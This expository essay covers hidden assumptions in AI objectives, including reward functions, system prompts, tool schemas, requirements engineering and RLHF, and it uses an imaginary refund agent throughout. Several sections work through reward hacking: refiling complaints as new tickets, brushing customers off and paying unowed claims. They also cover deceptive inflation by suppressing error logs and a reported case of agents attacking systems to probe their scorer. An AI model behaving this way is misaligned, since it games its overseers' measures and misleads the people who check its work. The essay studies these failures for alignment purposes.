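# Hidden Assumptions About the World in AI Objectives: Reward Functions, System Prompts and Tool Schemas

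## What it means for an objective to take a fact for granted

An AI system's objective specifies what the system should achieve. For a program that learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a formula that scores behaviour. For a language model working in a business, it consists mostly of written instructions, along with descriptions of the software functions the model can call. People write an objective with certain circumstances in mind, and they rely on facts about those circumstances that they don't write down. If those facts stop being true, the system can pursue the same objective as competently as before and do harm. Software engineers encountered this problem decades before anyone deployed a language model, and they have a precise account of it.

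### A refund agent

An imaginary online shop hands its refund requests to an AI agent, a language model that reads customers' messages and acts on them through the shop's software. The shop wants customers with a valid claim to get their money back promptly, and everyone else to get an honest answer. This is the intended goal, meaning what the designer wants to happen in the world, as opposed to what the objective contains. The shop's engineers tried to convey the goal in three places.

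A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a system does, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might earn a point for each ticket (the record of one customer's request) that it closes and that nobody reopens within seven days. This is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the shop's intended goal. It relies on the unstated assumption that customers whose problems persist will reopen their tickets within those seven days.

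Training on a reward produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the agent can meet. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward on average. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The chance that a dissatisfied customer reopens a ticket is part of the transition probabilities, not the reward function. The same reward function can therefore have a very different optimal policy in a world with different transition probabilities.

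The engineers have also written a system prompt, the standing set of instructions and facts that a language model receives before a conversation or task. It includes the sentence "Refunds are allowed within 30 days." The engineers meant 30 days from the date of purchase, which is reasonable if parcels arrive within a few days. But if a sofa takes six weeks to arrive, the refund period ends before the customer has seen it.

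Finally, the agent pays refunds by calling the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount). A tool schema consists of the name, description, argument types and defaults that a model uses to determine what a tool does and how to call it. In this schema, the amount is a number with no currency, which is enough as long as every order is in the same currency.

Each of these is a hidden premise, a fact about the world that an objective relies on but does not state. All of them may have been true in the design world, the conditions the engineers considered or tested in. But the agent operates in the deployment world, which may include sofas, foreign customers and people who give up after one unhelpful reply.

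### Requirements, specifications and what lies between them

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field its best-known formula, which they developed in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). In the notation of *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) it reads:

K, S ⊢ R

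R stands for the requirements, S for the specification of the machine, and K for the domain assumptions, meaning facts about the world in which the machine will work. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. On this account, requirements work is complete once someone has found a suitable K and S, and the remaining work is largely the technical task of implementing S.

The formula is necessary because a machine can rarely act directly on the thing its customer cares about. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors, and its specification may mention nothing else. Whether the customer gets the right result therefore also depends on facts about the equipment. A floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches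 below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car coasted only 4 inches, the same program would still meet its specification, but the car would stop 4.25 inches below the floor and passengers would have to step up to get out.

Jackson insists that the requirement R must follow from the stated facts and the specification "with no further knowledge of the environment". If an engineer can derive R only after adding another fact about the world, that fact was a hidden premise.

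*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) separates two conditions within the formula. K and S must be sufficient to deduce R, and they must be consistent with each other. Without the second condition, a designer could "prove" a system correct by assuming an impossible world, because anything follows from a contradiction. When the deduction fails, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a University of Waterloo course, suggest strengthening the specification, strengthening the assumptions and proving them valid, or weakening the requirement in consultation with the customer.

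In the AI case, R becomes the intended goal and K the facts that connect the objective to it. S is harder to carry over, because the lift's specification fixes behaviour, down to the moment the motor stops, while an AI objective usually fixes only what counts as success and leaves the behaviour to training or to the model's judgement. The designer therefore needs a stronger claim, that K together with *any* behaviour that does best by the objective entails the intended goal. This makes false premises more dangerous. A lift controller encounters one only when circumstances happen to expose it, whereas training searches over many behaviours and can settle on one that scores well precisely because a premise is false.

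Jackson's distinction between a definition and an assertion helps show where the gap arises. A warehouse manager can define the expected stock as the sum of all recorded receipts and issues. Saying that the actual stock equals the expected stock is an assertion about the warehouse, and it is false if somebody has been stealing. The shop can likewise define a "resolved" ticket as one that stays closed for seven days, but no definition can establish whether the customer got what the shop owed.

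### Turning wheels and a wet runway

The standard illustration of all this concerns an aircraft. Reverse thrust slows a jet after landing, and engaging it in the air is especially dangerous. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, credits the example to Jackson, and van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, traces the braking example to Jackson's 1995 book *Software Requirements & Specifications*. In Easterbrook's version it has four parts:

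- **Requirement:** reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- **Specification:** the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- **Domain fact about the sensors:** they send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **Domain fact about the wheels:** they turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

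The requirement follows from the other three statements by substitution. The software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so it uses turning wheels as a proxy. But on a wet runway the tyres can aquaplane, riding on a film of water without turning. The statement about the wheels is then false, and software that meets its specification blocks reverse thrust when the pilot needs it. The software would still pass every test against its specification. Easterbrook calls such testing verification and distinguishes it from validation, which checks whether the stated requirements and domain facts match reality.

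Both authors connect the example with Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, killing two people. The accident was more complicated than the example. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the thrust reversers and the spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) depended on compression of the landing gear's shock absorbers. Only the wheel brakes depended on wheel rotation. The crew had added speed because of a windshear warning, and the aircraft touched down lightly on its right gear, 770 metres along the runway. The left gear touched down about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The reversers and spoilers stayed locked until then, and the wheel brakes began working about four seconds later. A strong tailwind, standing water and worn tyres also made it harder to stop.

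So the wheel-pulse rule did not keep the reversers locked at Warsaw, and van Lamsweerde is right to write only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about the wheels. The same reasoning still applies, but the system's sign for "on the runway" was a compressed strut instead of a turning wheel. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* treats the problem as a gap between sensed and actual values. It recommends a separate variable, prefixed "sensed-", for every environmental condition that a system represents internally. Under that convention, the refund agent's reward would count sensed-resolved tickets.

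Some stand-ins are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "domain property" only for facts that always hold, as laws of nature do. He separates these from hypotheses, which usually hold, and from expectations about how people will behave. His example is a handbrake that releases itself when engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. Switching on the air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when nobody wants to drive off. The refund agent's reward depends on an expectation about customers, and its payment tool depends on a hypothesis about currencies. Jackson adds that the relevant facts are those that will hold once the machine is running, and a new machine can change people's habits. This is especially relevant to the expectation about customers, who may stop reopening tickets once they learn that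 it gets them nowhere.

### Which premises bear the load

Nobody could write down all of K. Jackson concedes that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and exercise on the wheels during the flight. To pick out the premises that matter, a designer can hold the objective fixed and imagine a world in which one premise is false and everything else is unchanged. The premise is load-bearing if behaviour that is optimal for the objective in that world no longer serves the intended goal.

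Let w be the design world, and let w′ be a world that differs from it only in that premise p is false. Then p is load-bearing if every policy that is optimal for the objective in w serves the intended goal there, but at least one policy that is optimal in w′ fails to serve it in w′. One failing policy is enough, because the designer can't be sure which of the optimal policies the system will adopt. For example, if ignoring a complaint earns as much reward as resolving it, the reward provides no incentive to resolve it rather than ignore it.

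The objective takes for granted that dissatisfied customers reopen their tickets. If the shop redesigns its website and removes the button for doing so, the agent can earn the maximum reward by closing every ticket at once with a polite apology, and customers with valid claims go unpaid. The objective does not take for granted that customers write in English. If some begin to write in Polish, an agent trained only on English may serve them badly, but the best policy for the reward is still to understand their requests and resolve them, so the fault lies in the agent's skill rather than in the objective. This is why the test concerns optimal behaviour rather than what the trained system happens to do.

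The test can miss a premise when another can take its place. If a dissatisfied customer can either reopen a ticket or file a complaint that reopens it automatically, removing one route changes little, and only removing both exposes the dependence. It also takes judgement to decide what "the rest of the world as it was" includes, since customers who lose the button may telephone or dispute the charge with their bank. The test doesn't measure how often a premise will be false, so engineers have to estimate that separately for each premise before they can decide which ones justify a design change.

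### Three failures that look similar

An agent can wrongly refuse a refund for several reasons that call for different repairs. Suppose the engineers had given the agent an extra point for every refund it refused. It would then have an incentive to refuse valid claims on the first day, even in the shop's home market. This is a wrong preference, because the objective rewards something the designer does not want even in the world the designer pictured. An objective with a false hidden premise does serve the designer's goal in that world. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A bonus for refusals would make sense in a shop where nearly every claim was fraudulent, and an engineer who believed that would have been relying on a factual assumption, so the classification depends on which world the designer had in mind.

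Better information can fix a false belief held by the system. For example, an agent might read an order dated 03/04 as 4 March when the order was placed on 3 April, and so refuse a customer who was still inside the 30-day window. Giving the agent the correct date solves the problem. But better information does not fix a false premise in the reward. An agent that knows customers rarely reopen tickets can exploit that fact more thoroughly than one that doesn't.

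An objective can also lack an instruction. Suppose someone who received a lamp as a gift asks for a refund on an order that another person paid for, and the system prompt contains no rule for gifts. The agent has to ask, guess or refuse. The late sofa is a different problem, because the objective covers that case but leads to the wrong response. The two problems often have the same cause, since an engineer who pictures every requester as the buyer will not think to write a rule about gifts. They can also have the same remedy. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) recommends adding a requirement, such as automatic reminders, where nobody can justify an assumption. The shop could have the agent write to each customer on the fifth day to ask whether the problem is solved.

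### A comparison with presupposition

Hidden premises are closely related to what linguists call presuppositions. A sentence presupposes something if the sentence and its negation both take it for granted. "Refund the customer's second order" and "Do not refund the customer's second order" both presuppose that the customer has placed a second order. An ordinary consequence of a sentence need not follow from its negation. If the lamp was among the orders, "The agent refunded every order" implies that the agent refunded the lamp, but "The agent did not refund every order" does not.

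Negating a written instruction is a quick way to find some of the facts it takes for granted, but only those that come with particular words, such as "second", "again" or "stop". Negating the shop's rule gives "Refunds are not allowed within 30 days", which reveals nothing about delivery times because no word in the sentence concerns delivery. The premise about delivery comes from how the sentence relates to what the shop wanted. A seller of software downloads could use the same sentence without depending on any fact about parcels. Negation works even less well for reward functions, since reversing the sign of a reward produces a different objective with its own premises.

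A failed presupposition is usually easier to notice than a failed hidden premise. A clerk told to refund a customer's second purchase will probably ask about it if only one is on file. But if a reward function treats tickets that stay closed as solved problems, it will keep awarding points when customers with unsolved problems stop reopening their tickets, and the totals may well improve.

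## Premises inside a reward function

The refund agent earns a point for every ticket that stays closed for seven days. A learning program needs more than that rule, because it maximises a total over time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the total in its standard form:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

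Each R is the reward for one step, in which an action a takes the world from one state s to the next. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they arrive. The formula leaves out the transition probabilities, which instrument reports the state, when the sum stops, and how the reward reaches the learner. Engineers can rely on unstated facts about any of these.

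| Part of the reward | What has to be true | How it can fail for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Features and their weights | The scored quantities matter, at the stated rate of exchange | Replies become instant, so an extra message costs the customer almost nothing |
| Features left out | They don't matter, or the agent can't change them | The agent gains the power to pay claims the shop doesn't owe |
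| Sensor or metric | The measure moves with the thing it stands for | Customers with unsolved problems stop reopening tickets |
| Dynamics | Actions have the same results as in the design world | A new courier loses parcels, so a careful answer solves fewer problems |
| Horizon, discount and stopping rule | Nothing important happens after the cut-off, and delay costs what the discount implies | A repaired lamp fails again on day eight |
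| Scoring channel | The recorded score moves only when the agent does the task | The agent can file a returning complaint as a new ticket |
| Human judgements, if the reward is learned | The judges saw and understood what mattered | The judges read the chat but not the payment records |

### One reward, two best policies

An agent that earns points only for closed tickets has no reason to keep its conversations short, so suppose the engineers also charge it 0.05 for each message. The agent can serve customers carefully, which takes 6 messages and leads to 5% of tickets reopening. It can also brush them off, which takes 2 messages and leads to 40% reopening. The average reward per ticket is then:

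- **Careful service:** 0.95 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.65
- **Brushing off:** 0.60 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.50

Careful service wins, and the engineers reasonably conclude that the reward works. Then the shop redesigns its website and puts the button for reopening a ticket behind a login page. Let q be the share of those reopenings that still occur. The two averages become:

- **Careful service:** 1 − 0.05q − 0.30 = 0.70 − 0.05q
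- **Brushing off:** 1 − 0.40q − 0.10 = 0.90 − 0.40q

Brushing off earns more when 0.35q is less than 0.2, that is, when q is below about 0.57. If every unsolved problem led to a reopened ticket before the redesign and only half do afterwards, careful service now earns 0.675 and brushing off earns 0.70. Nobody has edited the reward, but it now favours a policy that fails 40% of customers over one that fails 5%. The shop's average score also rises from 0.65 to 0.70 as the agent moves to the worse policy.

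The agent won't necessarily make that move. If the engineers stopped training it before the redesign, it may go on serving customers carefully for years, and the false premise will do no harm until somebody trains the agent again on live tickets.

The threshold also depends on the penalty per message. At a penalty of c, the four extra messages reduce the reward by 4c and prevent a reopening on 35% of tickets, so the best policy changes at q = 4c/0.35. With a penalty of 0.02, careful service remains the best policy until about three quarters of reopenings are lost. With a penalty of 0.0875, brushing customers off scores as well as careful service even if every dissatisfied customer reopens the ticket. An engineer who has only seen careful service win a test doesn't know how close the design is to the threshold.

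### Weights, omissions and measurements

The penalty of 0.05 per message also rests on an assumption about how long customers wait for replies. Twenty messages cancel out the reward for one solved problem, which may be fair if each reply takes a day but absurd if it takes two seconds.

Putting everything on one scale also limits which of the shop's preferences the reward can represent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a reward computed from the latest step can represent a preference only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, stress that anyone who writes such a reward accepts all five, usually without noticing. One axiom, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so a manager who thinks honesty and promptness can't be measured on one scale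 must still put them on one. This premise is more about the shop's values than about the world, but it is also unstated.

A feature that the formula doesn't mention has a weight of zero. The refund reward has no term for the money the agent pays out. That was harmless if a clerk approved every payment in the design world, since the agent couldn't give away money on its own. If the shop later removes the clerk, the agent can pay every claim, valid or not, in 2 messages, and perhaps 1% of those tickets will reopen. This policy scores 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, far more than careful service. The engineers cared about the money but left it out because they expected the agent to have no influence over it, an expectation that a new tool or permission can make false.

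In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) suggest that a reward could leave out attributes people value when somebody bases it on a partial view of the world. They cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on rewards with such omissions.

Other features cannot be read by any instrument, as with the aircraft software that had no sensor for "on the runway". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) models an agent that reports whether a piece of code is correct and an evaluator that rewards it for being right. If the evaluator can observe whether the code is correct, the reward favours true reports, but if it has to infer correctness from an imperfect picture of the code, the reward favours reports that agree with its inference. The written rule can be the same in both cases. For example, a program may grow until the evaluator's checks can no longer determine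 whether it works, and the unchanged rule then favours agreement with the evaluator's inference over truth.

### How the score reaches the learner

In the shop, the ticket system marks reopened tickets, a script counts the marks each night, and the training program receives a number. The reward depends on that number changing only because of how well the agent has served customers. When customers give up on reopening tickets, the records are still accurate but no longer track satisfaction. This differs from a failure of the scoring channel, in which the agent can alter the records without doing the task.

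If the agent has permission to create tickets, it can file each returning complaint as a new ticket, so no old ticket ever reopens. In the arithmetic above, q becomes zero and brushing off a complaint earns 0.90. The new ticket also gives the agent a chance to earn another point. The shop could fix this by penalizing the agent for repeat complaints or by removing its permission to create tickets.

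*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn reward, by the fix they need. Some need a change in what the agent is rewarded for. Others need a change in the environment, often to enforce a constraint that the designers had left implicit. The paper concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environmental constraints "jointly specify a task".

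The premise that agents cannot reach the channel becomes harder to defend as they get better at investigating their surroundings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked.

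### Discounts and endings

Engineers often include a discount to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, but it also affects what the agent should do. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes two facts about an environment that a discount of γ can represent. Later rewards may be worth less, as they are to an investor, or the process may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. On the second reading, a discount of 0.95 per message means that 5% of the remaining customers leave after each message. But customers are more likely to leave a rude agent than a helpful one, and the paper warns that a constant discount may be inaccurate when the agent's actions affect the chance of ending.

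If the shop dropped its penalty for messages and used that discount instead, careful service would earn 0.95 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.70, and brushing off would earn 0.60 × 0.95², or about 0.54. The best policy would still change as reopening became harder, at a q of about 0.52. The discount, which looks like a detail of the training algorithm, can therefore have almost the same effect as the explicit penalty.

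The effect of a discount depends on when episodes (complete runs of the task) end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a reward of 1 that arrives at the end of a successful episode. If all episodes have the same length, discounting shrinks every success equally and doesn't change which behavior ranks highest. If success ends an episode early, discounting also favors finishing sooner, so an early success can outrank a more probable later one. A discount γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) is enough to keep this distortion within ξ in episodes of at most H steps. For a limit of 5% over 100 steps, γ must be about 0.9995. With a discount of 0.99, a success at step 100 counts for only 0.37.

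Bowling and colleagues treat the choice of discount factor, γ, as part of the goal. One of their five axioms sets γ according to the designer's preferences about delay. If γ is 1, for example, the designer must not care which of two equally likely courses of events starts a step later, even if one is far better. A shop that promises prompt refunds does care about delay, so an undiscounted reward with no other penalty for waiting would misrepresent the shop's goal.

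A reward function also needs a value for everything after the episode ends, and software often sets it to zero. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, tests for this. Its agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending episodes early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, so anyone who ran only the −1 version would mistake the bias for skill.

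*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same pattern in rewards learned from demonstrations. The agent tries to prolong the episode if its rewards are always positive, and to end it if they are always negative. An always-negative reward failed to teach the task when an episode could end in several ways. The refund agent is penalized for each message until the ticket closes, so it also has a reason to end conversations. The engineers are relying on good service to be the quickest way to close a ticket and keep it closed.

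*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes episodes that end because the task is over from episodes cut off by a time limit. To learn behaviour that remains good beyond the limit, an algorithm should estimate the rewards that would have followed the cutoff. The shop's seven days are a time limit of this kind, so a lamp that breaks on day eight earns the agent the same point as a lamp that works for ten years.

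### Whether a reward can be aligned by itself

These cases support the argument that nobody can tell from a reward function's text alone whether it is aligned, meaning that it favours the behaviour its designer wants. Which behaviour it favours also depends on what the agent can do and where each action leads. The shop's reward, for example, favours careful service when q is 0.6 and brushing off when q is 0.5. On this view, alignment is a property of a reward and an environment together, although people often call the reward itself aligned or misaligned. An engineer who approves a reward therefore also accepts assumptions about the world, probably without having written them down.

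The objection that the shop just chose a bad reward is correct but incomplete. If the agent had instead earned a point when a customer's problem was really solved, the reopen button would be irrelevant. With the same penalty for messages, careful service would earn 0.65 and brushing customers off would earn 0.50 at every value of q.

The mathematics partly supports the reply. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's real preferences as a reward over outcomes, and the environment as a separate function that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. An agent that knew its environment and maximised those preferences would choose the best available policy in any environment. Bowling and colleagues likewise define goals as preferences over histories that "make no reference to the environment", which only limits which histories can happen. So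 a goal can be independent of the environment in which an agent pursues it.

But agents don't receive that goal. In the same model, the designer can't specify the real preferences exactly, so the agent maximises a proxy. The proxy may match the real preferences on every outcome that is possible in one environment and differ on an outcome that becomes possible in another. In the shop without its clerk, an agent that earned a point for each problem truly solved would still do best by paying every claim in two messages, because even a perfect measure of solved problems leaves out money. With a reward over true states, the designer also has to choose the horizon and the penalty for each message, and somebody still has to build an instrument that can measure the true state.

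*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines a reward as disentangled from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. According to a theorem in *f-IRL* (2020), a reward that is disentangled from every possible dynamics must depend only on the state, not on the agent's actions. But a reward that meets this condition can still fail. "The ticket is closed" describes only a state, yet rewarding it lets an agent succeed by closing tickets without helping the customers.

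The reply works best where a designer can state the whole goal and check it easily. Checkmate, for example, is a good reward against any opponent. For a refund desk, rewarding true states removes only the premise about the sensor, and the terms that describe those states can lose their meaning as the world changes. This dependence on the original setting can also be useful. Inverse Reward Design treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the world the designer had in mind.

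### What the judges saw and believed

Many goals are too hard to write as formulas, so engineers learn the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, judges compare pairs of outputs or records of behaviour. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then serve as the reward. The usual theory gives the probability that a judge prefers record s to record s′ as

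P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

where G is the total reward that the judge would assign to a record, β measures how consistently the judge chooses, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The formula takes it for granted that the judge has seen everything that happened. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list other premises that the method inherited from older fields. Control theory, for example, expects a reward to stay the same over time, whereas people's preferences drift.

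Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when the judge sees only part of the record. In their model, the judge sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each course of events s that could have produced them, then compares average totals under that belief. Standard training ignores this step, so the reward model learns how good a record looks to the judge. The policy that is best by this measure can make judges overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or sacrifice real value to stop judges from underestimating it, which they call overjustification. They proved that if events fully determine the observations, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must do at least one of these, compared with a truly optimal policy that the learned reward does not rank as best.

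In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs two pieces of software while a judge reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages from the second installation. When the log doesn't mention that installation, the judge considers how likely it is that the agent hid a failure rather than never tried. If the judge is trusting enough, hiding errors is the agent's best policy. The researchers calculated the level of suspicion at which the best policy changes, and the simulated agents they trained switched at exactly that level. The learned reward therefore depends on the judge's belief about how often agents hide errors, although the reward model's description does not mention this belief.

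A more suspicious judge doesn't always help. Suppose the refund agent's judge reads its messages but can't see the shop's payment records. One agent checks the order, promises a refund and pays it, in 6 messages. Another promises a refund in 2 messages and never pays. If the judge assigns the same probability h to each promise having been kept and subtracts 0.05 per message, its estimates are h − 0.30 and h − 0.10. The agent that doesn't pay scores higher for every value of h. The judge would need to see the payment records, or at least some evidence that depends on whether the refund was paid.

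Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for what judges couldn't see, using four small simulations with artificial judges whose beliefs the algorithm knew. Ordinary training found the true best policy in none of them. Training that modelled the beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Correction is difficult because different goals can produce identical feedback. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, no number of comparisons will reveal how much the judge dislikes suppression. Where the feedback does determine the goal, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

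It is unrealistic to assume that a person has a full belief about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling judges as estimating a few features of what happened. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand earned approval for grasping a ball when the hand had only moved in front of it. If the trainers know that the judges believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré also point out that seeing everything isn't enough, since a judge may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

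Human preferences can also depend on what people expect the agent to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a judge who prefers the start of a promising path, wrongly expecting the trained agent to handle the rest of it well. An agent that follows this preference can end up with a worse policy than one that learned to take an easier path. In an accompanying human study, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities led to a statistically significant change in their preferences.

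A reward model can also lack information that the judges had. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a model that scores only the current observation can't distinguish two histories that end in the same observation. For example, a reply of "please try again tomorrow" may be reasonable the first time and outrageous the fifth. Adding an estimate of the hidden state helps, but the estimate relies on a learned model of the dynamics, and that model's errors carry through to the reward.

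AI systems now do some of this judging, and their judgments also rest on premises. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested automated judges on records of agents using tools. Accuracy was fairly stable for records under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly, and they gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. An agent trained on these judgments could increase its reward by adding useless steps. Examining a reward model's internal workings may reveal such biases, which can be hard to see from its scores alone.

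### Learning a reward in one world and using it in another

*GIFT* (2026), a method for adapting robots' rewards to new situations, notes that standard reward learning assumes the situations in training and in use come from the same distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why a mismatch matters by splitting a learned reward into a part that tracks what people find acceptable and a spurious part. For example, the shop's judges may have preferred replies that quoted an order number because only careful replies in their sample did so. The refund agent can then learn to quote the number in every reply, including those that dismiss customers. In a simple example from the second paper, training on a reward that seemed predictive lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

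Rewards inferred from behaviour are especially fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that a wide class of data can't distinguish between rewards that give each action the same average value under the training dynamics. For the refund agent, ignoring the message charge, one alternative to the original reward gives nothing for a ticket that stays closed, 19 points for a ticket that reopens after careful service and 1.5 points for one that reopens after a brush-off. In the design world, where the reopening rates are 5% and 40%, both rewards give careful service an average of 0.95 and brushing off an average of 0.60. An observer who watched somebody maximise one of them couldn't tell which it was. But if a faulty batch of sofas doubled the reopening rates, each action's average would fall under the original reward and double under the alternative.

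The general theorem is that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a learned reward function can fit all the behaviour perfectly and still assign any average reward to an action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the standard models of human behaviour can't guarantee the right optimal policy after a change in the dynamics or the discount, even if the model describes the person correctly. A change in the starting state doesn't cause this problem.

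Learned rewards can include hints about how to reach a goal. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) considers rewards that add a bonus for moving to a promising state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it. These adjustments cancel out along a path, so they leave the best policy unchanged. But an algorithm may attach the bonus to the action that leads to the promising state. If that action later leads somewhere else, the adjustments no longer cancel out and the agent follows an outdated hint.

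In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how accurate the learner's assumptions need to be. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the learner is wrong about the dynamics, or about the discount factor of the person it observes, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, however small the error.

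These worst-case results don't imply that a typical learned reward is useless in a new environment. Skalse and Abate expect that restricting the set of candidate rewards could avoid some of these problems, provided that the true reward stays in the set. The learner can rule out the refund agent's twin reward, for instance, by considering only rewards that depend on the state and action, not on what happens next. The type of data also matters. A judge who compares a closed ticket with a reopened one directly reveals which is better, and Skalse and colleagues showed that, in theory, enough such comparisons determine the reward for every event that can occur in training. The comparisons don't constrain the reward for events that were impossible in training, such as a payment that no clerk has approved.

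## Inferring what the designer meant from the reward and the world it was written for

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it on lawns and dirt paths, writes a reward that produces good routes there, and never thinks about lava. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the world she wrote it for. Her reward gives lava a weight of zero, but her tests contained no lava, so any other weight would have produced the same routes. The zero is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind the robot crossing lava.

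They compare this with ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a designer who wanted different behaviour in her test world would probably have written a different reward. This inference doesn't extend to places she never considered.

### The designer's problem and its inverse

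A reward design problem consists of a true reward, a model of the design world, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the robot would behave under each proxy. The designer tries to pick a proxy that leads to behaviour she values in the design world. In the inverse problem, the robot has the other three components and the proxy she picked, but not the true reward, and it calculates the probability of each candidate true reward.

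Each reward is a weighted sum of features, written w·φ(ξ). Here ξ is a trajectory, meaning one complete course of behaviour, φ(ξ) counts its features (steps taken, grass cells crossed and so on), and w holds the weights. If w* stands for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy's weights and M for the design world, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)])

The expectation E averages over the trajectories the robot would follow in M if it maximised w̃. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after the robot has seen the proxy:

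P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability beforehand, and φ̃ is the average feature count that w̃ produces in the design world. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w·φᵢ) over every proxy i the designer could have written. It measures how well the alternatives would have done if w were the true reward. If they would all have done equally well, we learn nothing from her choice among them.

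This constant takes a lot of computation. For each term, the robot must solve a planning problem to find how it would behave under that proxy, and the set of possible proxies is usually enormous or infinite. The robot can't ignore the constant, because its value differs between candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies, plans for each and adds up the results. They found it helped to include the candidate w in the sample. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible trajectories in the design world. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. In effect, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the design world, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

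### A lava cell that nobody tested

Suppose the robot considers two candidates for the true reward. Both subtract 1 per step, but one gives lava a weight of 0 and the other a weight of −10. The design world contains no lava, so the two candidates give the same value to every trajectory there. This makes exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w) the same for both, so the posterior equals the prior.

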